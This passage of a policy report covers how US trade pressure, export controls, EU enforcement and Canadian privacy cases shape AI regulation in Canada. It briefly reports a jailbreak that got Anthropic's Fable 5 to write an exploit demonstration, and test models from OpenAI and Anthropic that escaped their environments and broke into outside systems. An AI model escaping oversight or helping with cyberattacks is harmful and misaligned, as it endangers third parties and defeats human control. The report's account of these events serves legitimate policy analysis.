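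Washington's reaction to a tax on large platforms is a poor guide to how it would treat a Canadian AI safety law. The tax took money from American companies and gave them nothing in return. A duty to test models for dangerous capabilities would resemble what California and New York already require, so American companies might find it easier to accept. American pressure didn't end AIDA, which died with the parliamentary session. The government has since tabled the Safe Social Media Act, which would apply mostly to American companies, so it evidently doesn't regard every digital law as too risky.

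Companies can also resist a Canadian law without their government's help. Meta responded to the Online News Act in August 2023 by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, which removed its obligation to pay. News links in Canada were worth less to Meta than the cost of complying. A demanding AI law that applied only in Canada could likewise lead companies to withdraw services, which is an argument for Canadian rules that match those of a larger market.

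### What the North American trade agreement allows

CUSMA has been in force since July 2020, and its Chapter 19 covers digital trade. The text predates ChatGPT, but several provisions limit how Canada could regulate AI that comes from the United States or Mexico.

Under Article 19.16, Canada can't require an American company to hand over its software's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software in Canada. The chapter defines an algorithm broadly, as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". But a regulator or court may demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, provided the code is protected from unauthorised disclosure.

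This article would probably prohibit a law that made every AI developer deposit its code with a Canadian regulator before launch, but allow one that let the regulator inspect a hiring system's code after complaints of discrimination. The EU AI Act's provision would fit the article quite well, because it gives authorities access to a high-risk system's source code on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess whether the system conforms and other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

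The article's wording also fits modern AI poorly. A large model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Programmers don't write them as source code, and it is doubtful whether they are an algorithm "expressed in" source code. Training data isn't source code either. The article therefore seems to leave Canada free to demand information about training data, risk assessments, test results and incident reports, which are most of what AI laws require. Letting a government institute prompt a model and record its outputs wouldn't expose the code.

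**Data location.** Article 19.12 prohibits Canada from requiring a company to use or locate computing facilities in the country as a condition of doing business there. A law that required American chatbot companies to keep Canadians' conversations on Canadian servers would conflict with it. The chapter doesn't apply to government procurement or to information a government holds, so a federal department can still require Canadian servers for its own AI system.

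Article 19.11 of CUSMA protects cross-border transfers of data for business, including personal data. Canada may restrict these transfers for a legitimate public policy objective if the restriction isn't disguised protectionism and goes no further than necessary. Article 19.12 has no such exception of its own, but CUSMA's general exceptions, for purposes such as protecting life or enforcing privacy law, also apply to the digital chapter.

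The chapter therefore rules out some forms of AI regulation but allows most of it. Its limits on regulation have also worried American officials. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew its support for similar rules on source code and data flows in World Trade Organization negotiations, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies.

The agreement expires in 2036 unless all three governments extend it, with their first joint review scheduled for July 2026. If all three confirm they want to continue, the agreement gets a new 16-year term. If one declines, they hold a review every year, and the existing rules stay in force in the meantime. A review doesn't change the digital chapter by itself. Rewriting Article 19.16, for instance, would take a separate amendment approved by all three countries.

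The review matters more as an occasion for bargaining. The United States can withhold its confirmation until Canada changes a law the US dislikes, and can do so again each year. It can also threaten to leave CUSMA on six months' notice. That threat is serious because goods that met the agreement's rules of origin were exempt from the broad tariffs Trump put on Canada in 2025. A Canadian minister considering an AI bill therefore has to think about exports of car parts and aluminium as well as the wording of Chapter 19.

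### The export controls of June 2026

By October 2026, the US government had a large say in when American companies released their most capable models, under a framework it hadn't published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats this as a licensing system in practice. His open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to the Canadian government, which had been relying on such sharing.

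An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the framework, under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the request came with the threat of immediate export controls. The US government made that threat credible ten days after the order.

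On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

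On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

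The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak.

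Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's tests were right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular capability from them.

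### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. American export rules cover technology as well as physical goods, and the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

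The rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that answering a prompt is such a release. The user receives text, and the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2016, the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

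The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But in a comparable case, the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States already excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

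The letter also cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied its restriction to every foreign national, including Canadians. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members doubted that existing law already covered it.

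A Canadian customer could have done little in the meantime. CUSMA wouldn't have helped the Canadian government much either, because Article 32.2 lets each country take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests.

### What the order meant for users

People in Canada and everywhere else lost access to Fable 5 from the evening of 12 June until 1 July, about 19 days. They could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before then, so few Canadian companies can have built much on it. A ban on a model that had been in use for a year would have done far more damage.

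Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, reports that Anthropic had given the Canadian government and a small number of other countries, companies and organisations access to Mythos earlier in June. On 26 June the US government began to ease its controls, but it approved Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, but Anthropic was still discussing with officials how to extend access to Mythos 5 to its international partners. A Canadian agency that wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in its own networks therefore had to wait for the US government to decide.

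Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 14 June that the US AI restrictions were "something that can happen with overreliance on certain models" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to diversify. Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez called the American decision a "massive wake-up call", though his company sells an alternative to American models and stood to gain from the alarm.

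When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to satisfy the American government. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic announced one new classifier for the product it was restoring worldwide, so the safeguard and its extra blocks also apply to a programmer in Winnipeg.

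This is regulatory spillover through imports, and it happened much faster than anything in the GDPR studies and without a safety statute. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to future models, time to test them before release and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Canadians may be safer because of those tests, but their government has no say in what US officials test for or what counts as a pass.

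On 26 June, Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that only users in the United States would get early access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request. A company can restrict a product by country far more easily than by nationality, since it already knows roughly where its customers are. If future orders restrict access by location instead of nationality, Americans may keep a model that Canadians lose, and fewer American customers would then have a reason to complain.

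### Which dependence matters for which rules

Export controls differ from the market pressure behind the Brussels effect because the supplier no longer decides whether to serve a market. They can prevent a company from serving Canada even if it wants to, regardless of the size of the Canadian market.

The US government has reasons to use this power sparingly. Rozenshtein notes that the government wanted a quick settlement with Anthropic because a long ban on a leading model could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Foreign customers who expect another shutdown will look for other suppliers or models they can download and run themselves. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests the order may be an early sign of governments treating AI access as a security matter. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created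 a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finalised their framework in early August and declined to make it public, so foreign customers can't tell what would trigger another order.

Canada depends more on the United States than on the EU, both for trade and for advanced models. This dependence most affects whether Canadians can use the newest American systems and how far Parliament will go with laws that cost American platforms money. It has produced fewer rules for ordinary AI products than dependence on the EU has, because the United States has no general federal AI statute and the state laws on frontier models cover only a few very large developers. A Canadian company that sells hiring software or medical AI abroad faces stricter rules in Europe than in the United States, even if Europe is its smaller market.

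Finding new customers in Europe would therefore reduce only part of Canada's exposure. It would make the economy less vulnerable to American tariffs and bring more Canadian firms under the EU AI Act. A Toronto company that sold all its software in Germany but built it on an American model could still be left without a product if it suddenly lost access to that model and had no replacement ready.

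## Enforcement cases across borders

The American order of June 2026 took effect within hours because Anthropic is an American company, with its staff and assets in the United States. A European or Canadian regulator has to act against the same company from abroad. It can write to any company, but if the company refuses to cooperate, the regulator needs power over something the company values, such as an office, a bank account or access to customers.

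### The AI Office's first four months

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model so that it can run its own evaluations, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also restrict sales of a model in the EU or make the developer withdraw it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine.

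The European Commission's AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers for a year, and it still prefers them as a first step. It may use these formal powers where the dialogues aren't enough.

The EU AI Office is small for the job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would bring the two teams to about 110 people, subject to the 2027 EU budget. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, described the expansion as already under way, but Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also reports that the posts are expected to become available during 2027. Lawfare's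 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, saw the requests as a change from the previous year's "very cooperative" supervision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes their contents, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

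The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. She didn't name the companies that received safety questions. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

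In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three organisations. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

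The Commission asked for more information in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions, which covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

No fine or order had followed by 6 December. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

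The Commission might also lose such a case. Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far. The companies' location is a smaller obstacle, because both have offices in Dublin and many paying customers in Europe.

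Some European politicians already find enforcement too slow. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said it was "not on the level" he would like. But four months without a fine isn't unusual for a new law. The first large GDPR fine on an American technology company, €50 million against Google in France, came in January 2019, almost eight months after that regulation began to apply. The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate.

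If the Commission orders more secure testing at OpenAI or Anthropic, Canadians will probably benefit too, because testing is hard to confine to one market.

### National authorities

The AI Office supervises only some AI systems, so the Calgary hiring-software firm with a client in Stuttgart would deal mainly with a German regulator. The EU's member states have been slow to appoint such authorities, which they were due to do by 2 August 2025. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of those eight as awaiting final adoption.

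On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had appointed both of the authorities the Act requires. Twelve had partly done so, and six had appointed neither. Germany was among the twelve because its parliament hadn't yet passed the law that would give the job to the Federal Network Agency.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a more complete picture as of September, listing 72 bodies in 30 European countries, with authorities still undefined only in Bulgaria and Iceland. Some of the apparent progress may come from a looser count, since the database includes Austrian and Belgian bodies that hadn't been formally appointed in June. Sources also disagree about Denmark. The Future of Life Institute lists a Danish law that appointed authorities in August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder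 men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark still had no national supervisor.

These delays have had little effect so far on high-risk systems, because the rules for those systems don't apply yet, but the bans already apply. If a Canadian firm had sold a banned emotion-recognition tool to an employer in a country without an authority, probably no one there would have stopped it.

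### Clearview AI

The privacy cases against Clearview AI have run for much longer. Clearview, a New York company, sells a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, and the software returns matching pictures with links to the web pages where they appeared. To build it, Clearview copied billions of photographs from public websites without asking the people in them.

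Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner investigated Clearview with the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. In February 2021, they concluded that the company had collected Canadians' images without consent and for an inappropriate purpose. Clearview had stopped serving Canadian customers in July 2020, during the investigation, but it rejected the findings and wouldn't commit to deleting Canadians' images.

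The investigation therefore succeeded only against the parts of Clearview's business that depended on Canadian customers. Regulators could also act against the customers. In June 2021, the federal commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the law by using Clearview. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police for using it.

European regulators then imposed a series of fines on the company:

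| Country | When | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview's fines in euros total €95.7 million, and there appears to be no public record that it has paid any of them. The company has no office in the EU and says the GDPR doesn't apply to it. After the Dutch decision, its chief legal officer called the fine unenforceable.

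He had a point, at least about collecting the money, because American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments, though they often enforce foreign judgments that award compensation to a private party. The Dutch regulator has therefore considered holding Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, which could make travel to Europe risky for the managers.

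The British case was about whether the regulator had jurisdiction. Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, and in 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because it thought the law didn't cover services to such bodies. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that a private company can't rely on its customers' status as foreign governments, and that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, even though its customers did the monitoring. More than three years after the fine, the case went back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

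In Canada, the three provincial authorities ordered Clearview in December 2021 to stop collecting images of people in their provinces and to delete those it had. In British Columbia, Clearview replied that it couldn't tell which faces belonged to people from the province. But the order required only its best efforts, and Clearview had already taken steps to exclude images from Illinois. The province's Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2024, and in 2026 the Court of Appeal also accepted that the province's law could apply to the company.

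In May 2025, Alberta's Court of King's Bench also held that the provincial law applied to Clearview, but it struck down part of the rules. Alberta let organisations collect "publicly available" information without consent, but defined the term so narrowly that it left out most of the internet. The judge found that this restricted freedom of expression too much, because ordinary search engines would also have needed consent. The court left in place the separate requirement to have a reasonable purpose. The part it struck down had applied to local companies as well as foreign ones.

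None of these rulings can get a photograph deleted from a server in the United States. Clearview's opponents got more from American courts, using an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting their biometric data without consent. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of separate lawsuits. Clearview didn't have enough money to pay damages, so the people covered by the settlement received a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about US$52 million at the time. Canadians were not entitled to a share simply because they were in the database.

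### Canadian investigations of OpenAI and X

The federal Privacy Commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2023 after a complaint that ChatGPT had used someone's personal information without consent. The privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined in May. The four regulators set out to examine whether OpenAI had valid consent, gave people access to their data, and collected only what it needed for a reasonable purpose. They don't appear to have published findings by February 2026, and by then OpenAI had released several new generations of models.

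Italy's regulator moved faster. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a form that Europeans could use to object to OpenAI training on their data. That week OpenAI also gave users everywhere a setting that kept their chats out of training. Canadians therefore got the new setting, but not the age check or the objection form.

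In February 2025, the federal commissioner began investigating whether X, the social media company, had used Canadians' personal information to train AI models such as Grok, the chatbot developed by its sister company xAI. Ireland's regulator had already dealt with a similar complaint. In August 2024, it asked the High Court in Dublin, where X has its European headquarters, to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May and August, and it made the commitment permanent in September. The commitment didn't protect Canadians, because a company can easily sort posts by the user's country before training.

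In January 2026, the commissioner extended the investigation to xAI and to sexualised deepfakes of real people that Grok had produced. At about the same time, X announced that it would stop Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. This restriction applied to all users. X said it would block some other ways of making such images only in countries where they were illegal.

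Canadians benefited from the change, but the Canadian investigation is unlikely to have caused it. Most of the pressure came from elsewhere. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and the British regulator and California's attorney general had opened investigations. The Commission opened its own later that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

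If a company refuses the federal commissioner's recommendations, he has to take the company to the Federal Court, which hears the case from the beginning. The commissioner's office found in April 2019 that Facebook had broken the law in the Cambridge Analytica affair, and Facebook rejected the recommendations. The Federal Court of Appeal did not rule for the commissioner until September 2024. The fines proposed in Bill C-36 would strengthen the regulator's position against companies like X and OpenAI. But Canada would have the same trouble collecting them from a company like Clearview as France and Italy have had.

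### Pressure on OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the town's secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided the messages didn't meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent threat.

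After the press reported this, AI minister Evan Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. He said after their meeting on 24 February that he was disappointed. Two days later, OpenAI wrote to him and committed to apply more flexible criteria for alerting the police, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and improve its detection of people who return after a ban. It had discovered that the attacker had opened a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

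Ottawa won changes from OpenAI within about a week of the first press reports, although it had no statute under which it could order them. The public was angry and the government was already working on an online safety law, so OpenAI had a reason to show that it could act without one. This was impressively fast compared with the privacy cases, but the commitments are voluntary. If OpenAI raised its threshold again next year, no Canadian authority could fine it for that, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Bill C-34 would give some of this a legal basis by requiring chatbots to have crisis protocols.

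If OpenAI reports more conversations to the police under the new criteria, it will also report more people who were writing fiction or venting, and those users will lose some privacy. It's hard to weigh this against the benefits without knowing how many reports the company makes and how many turn out to matter.

A direct line to Canadian police helps only in Canada, but OpenAI could apply the more flexible criteria to all its users. Canadian pressure would then have changed how it treats people in countries that had not asked for the change.

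### What gave regulators leverage

In the model of a firm's choice, Clearview's profit from the European market is about zero, so a ban there would barely reduce its profit. Fines don't change its choice if nobody can collect them. OpenAI has far more to lose in Europe, and the Commission could restrict its models there without help from an American court. Controlling market access is probably the most useful way for a regulator to influence a foreign AI developer, but it is less effective in a smaller market, as Canada found when Meta blocked news there.

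A local office also helps enforcement, because a court in the country can give orders to people who have to obey them. The Irish regulator got a commitment from X in days with the help of the High Court. Canada has some of this leverage over the large American companies with staff in Toronto or Vancouver, but none over a developer that serves Canadians only through a website.

When a company has no local office, courts in its home country can enforce a foreign order against it, but they can also block the order. In 2017, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, because the company was selling products based on a British Columbia firm's trade secrets. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States. The next year, a British Columbia court refused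 to lift the order, which still bound Google in Canada, where it does a great deal of business. Canadian orders are therefore much easier to enforce for content shown in Canada than for content shown in the United States, where American law may give such orders little force.

These cases are too few to show how much each kind of leverage matters. OpenAI has offices abroad, many foreign customers and a reputation to protect, so we can't attribute its concessions to any one of these. Clearview is also unusual because regulators object to the database that is its whole product, whereas most AI developers could comply with an order and still have something to sell.

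Well-known cases are also a biased sample, because companies that resist regulators are more likely to end up in court decisions and headlines than those that change their product after a single letter. The AI Office sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies in August, and some may have corrected their documents without anyone outside noticing. Small foreign developers are missing from the record too, because a Canadian regulator with limited staff is unlikely to spend years pursuing a little-known company with a few hundred Canadian users, even if its product seriously harms them.

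## Ethics declarations and provincial law

Canada's privacy regulators pursued Clearview AI and OpenAI under general privacy laws because the country has no AI statute for them to enforce. Canadians have nevertheless written their own AI norms. Two ethics declarations from 2018 are named after Canadian cities, and Quebec, Ontario and Alberta have since put some duties into law.

### How the Montréal Declaration was made

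The Université de Montréal, not the Quebec government, produced the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence. The university began the project on 3 November 2017 and released the final text on 4 December 2018. It worked with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency, according to Mila's *Official launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). CIDOB's *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a Barcelona think tank's database, wrongly attributes the declaration to a municipality.

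Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the university, led the drafting committee. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Joëlle Pineau also helped write the principles. Pineau taught at McGill University and directed the Montréal AI lab of Facebook, one of the largest AI developers.

The team started with a preliminary list of seven values and consulted the public on it. The *Report Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence 2018* (2018) records 15 workshops between February and October, with more than 500 participants. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists events in public libraries, a museum and a university classroom. Participants discussed scenarios set a few years ahead in fields such as health, justice and work, then proposed responses, such as a certification scheme or a new public policy. The participants included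 experts and industry representatives, so the results do not measure public opinion.

The discussions changed the text. Participants treated discrimination and the sharing of economic benefits as separate problems, and the final version replaces the single value of justice with a principle for each. They also asked for principles on caution and the environment. Some people asked whether there were already too many such manifestos and whether writing principles for AI condoned it. The organisers replied that criticism alone would neither stop the technology nor influence it.

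The final Montréal Declaration has ten principles: well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity and inclusion, prudence, responsibility, and sustainable development. Each includes more specific statements, some of which read like draft legislation. The declaration states that people should know whether an AI system made a decision about them, and that chatbot users should be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. It also states that developers should test systems before putting them on the market and open the tests to public authorities, and that a human should make the final choice in decisions that affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation, if time and circumstances permit.

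The Declaration sets a lower standard of responsibility for accidents than Quebec law does. It states that if a system has proved reliable and people used it as intended, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on its developers or users for the harm it causes. Under Quebec's Civil Code, however, the victim of an unsafe product can win compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault.

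CIDOB counted more than 2,200 individual signatories to the Montréal Declaration. The project's website also listed 277 signatory organisations at one point and 306 later. One page of the earlier list, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, has 23 entries, of which 14 are Canadian and four French, though one company seems to appear twice. The signatories on that page include a construction company, the professional order of Quebec's land surveyors, the Quebec Liberal Party and AssessFirst, a French firm that sells software for assessing job candidates. The Declaration provides for no inspections or penalties, so a job applicant can learn little from AssessFirst's signature about how its software would assess her.

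### The Toronto Declaration

Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, launched the Toronto Declaration on 16 May 2018 at RightsCon, a human rights conference. The declaration is named after Toronto only because the conference was held there that year. According to Access Now (2018), a committee of activists and academics contributed to the draft, and more than 30 experts worked on it at a one-day meeting before the launch. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it immediately.

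The Toronto Declaration is much narrower than the Montréal Declaration. It covers equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, and sets out what governments and companies should do to prevent discrimination and compensate people who suffer it. It is also based on existing human rights law, while the Montréal Declaration grew out of a public consultation on which values mattered.

Access Now described the resulting framework as legally binding, which is true only of the human rights treaties behind it, and only for the states that ratified them. The Toronto Declaration itself created no new duties, and the treaties generally don't bind companies directly. The Toronto approach still has a practical advantage, because a Canadian rejected by biased hiring software can already file a complaint under human rights legislation. The Montréal Declaration covers far more, including loneliness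 and the energy use of data centres, but there is no tribunal to hear complaints about much of it.

### What followed from the Montréal text

The Government of Canada cites the Montréal Declaration in its 2026 AI strategy as proof that Canada "has led the world on AI governance before". The strategy gives no example of a law, company or product that changed because of the Declaration. It also counts the Declaration, a university's initiative, as a national achievement.

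The project's organisers themselves say the Declaration has had influence. A notice from the Montréal Declaration (2022) announces a report on four years of initiatives based on its principles or "inspired by" them. The organisers prepared the report by consulting the Declaration's authors, partners and signatories, who all have some interest in showing that it mattered.

Citations are better evidence, and the clearest ones indirectly link the Montréal Declaration to the EU AI Act, which now binds Canadian exporters. In 2018, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared six sets of AI principles, including an early version of the Declaration, for a project called AI4People. The European Commission's expert group on AI cited AI4People in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and recital 27 of the Act refers to those guidelines.

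This evidence doesn't show that any duty in the Act would be different without the Montréal Declaration. The six documents overlapped heavily, and many more soon followed. A 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them. When a later law includes one of these ideas, it is rarely possible to tell which document the idea came from.

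### Whether declarations change what developers do

No study appears to have measured whether organisations behaved differently after signing the Montréal Declaration. The closest experiment tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven situations involving an ethical choice, such as whether to report a problem. They told some participants to consider the code and didn't mention it to the others. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

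The experiment measured what people said they would do after brief exposure to a code. A company that trained its staff for years, or made promotion depend on following the principles, might get a different result, but few declarations require such measures.

A 2023 study by David Widder and colleagues suggests why principles addressed to developers may have little effect. They surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. Many already had ethical concerns about their work, but their employers' incentives and the fear of losing a job or a visa limited how far they could act on them. A declaration can call for more testing, but it doesn't protect an engineer who refuses to release an undertested product. A law that makes the company liable at least gives her manager a reason to listen to her. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's data are consistent with this, since companies cited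 the EU AI Act far more often than any voluntary framework.

### Quebec's rule on automated decisions

Quebec's privacy law contains the most developed provincial rule on AI. The province's private-sector privacy act took effect in 1994 and was the first in Canada, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. It predates both the GDPR and the EU's 1995 directive. The government introduced a major reform in June 2020. This reform, now known as Law 25, received assent on 22 September 2021 as Québec's *An Act to modernize legislative provisions* (2021). The law firm Lavery lists the rule on automated decisions among the provisions that took effect two years later.

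Section 12.1 of Québec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993) applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. If a Montreal lender's software refuses a loan without any employee looking at the application, the lender must tell the applicant that the decision was automated, no later than when it gives her the result. If she asks, it must also tell her what personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the refusal, and that she has the right to have the information corrected. The lender must let her put her case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision, but the section doesn't require that employee to change it.

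A lender that fails to give the notice or the chance to respond faces an administrative penalty of up to $10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a lender with a turnover of $20 million, the maximum is half a year's revenue. The EU AI Act has more lenient penalties for small companies. The regulator must consider the lender's ability to pay, and can't impose the penalty if the lender has promised to fix the problem and kept that promise.

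Courts can impose fines of up to $25 million or 4 per cent of turnover for a separate list of offences. The list doesn't name automated decisions, but it includes disobeying an order from the regulator. If a company breaks the act intentionally or through gross fault and injures someone, a court must award at least $1,000 in punitive damages.

Section 12.1 covers only decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing, so if an employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the lender can argue that a person made the decision and the section doesn't apply. The Federal Court accepted a similar distinction in *Haghshenas v Canada*, a 2023 immigration case that Chambers describes. It found the use of AI irrelevant to procedural fairness because an officer had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the equivalent gap in the GDPR in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself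 be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Quebec's courts can adopt that reasoning but don't have to.

### What Quebec took from the GDPR

The resemblance to European law is strong, though Quebec did not copy the GDPR's rule exactly.

| | GDPR | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information |
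| Basic rule | Prohibited, with exceptions such as explicit consent | Allowed, with notice |
| Explanation | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Reasons, and the principal factors and parameters |
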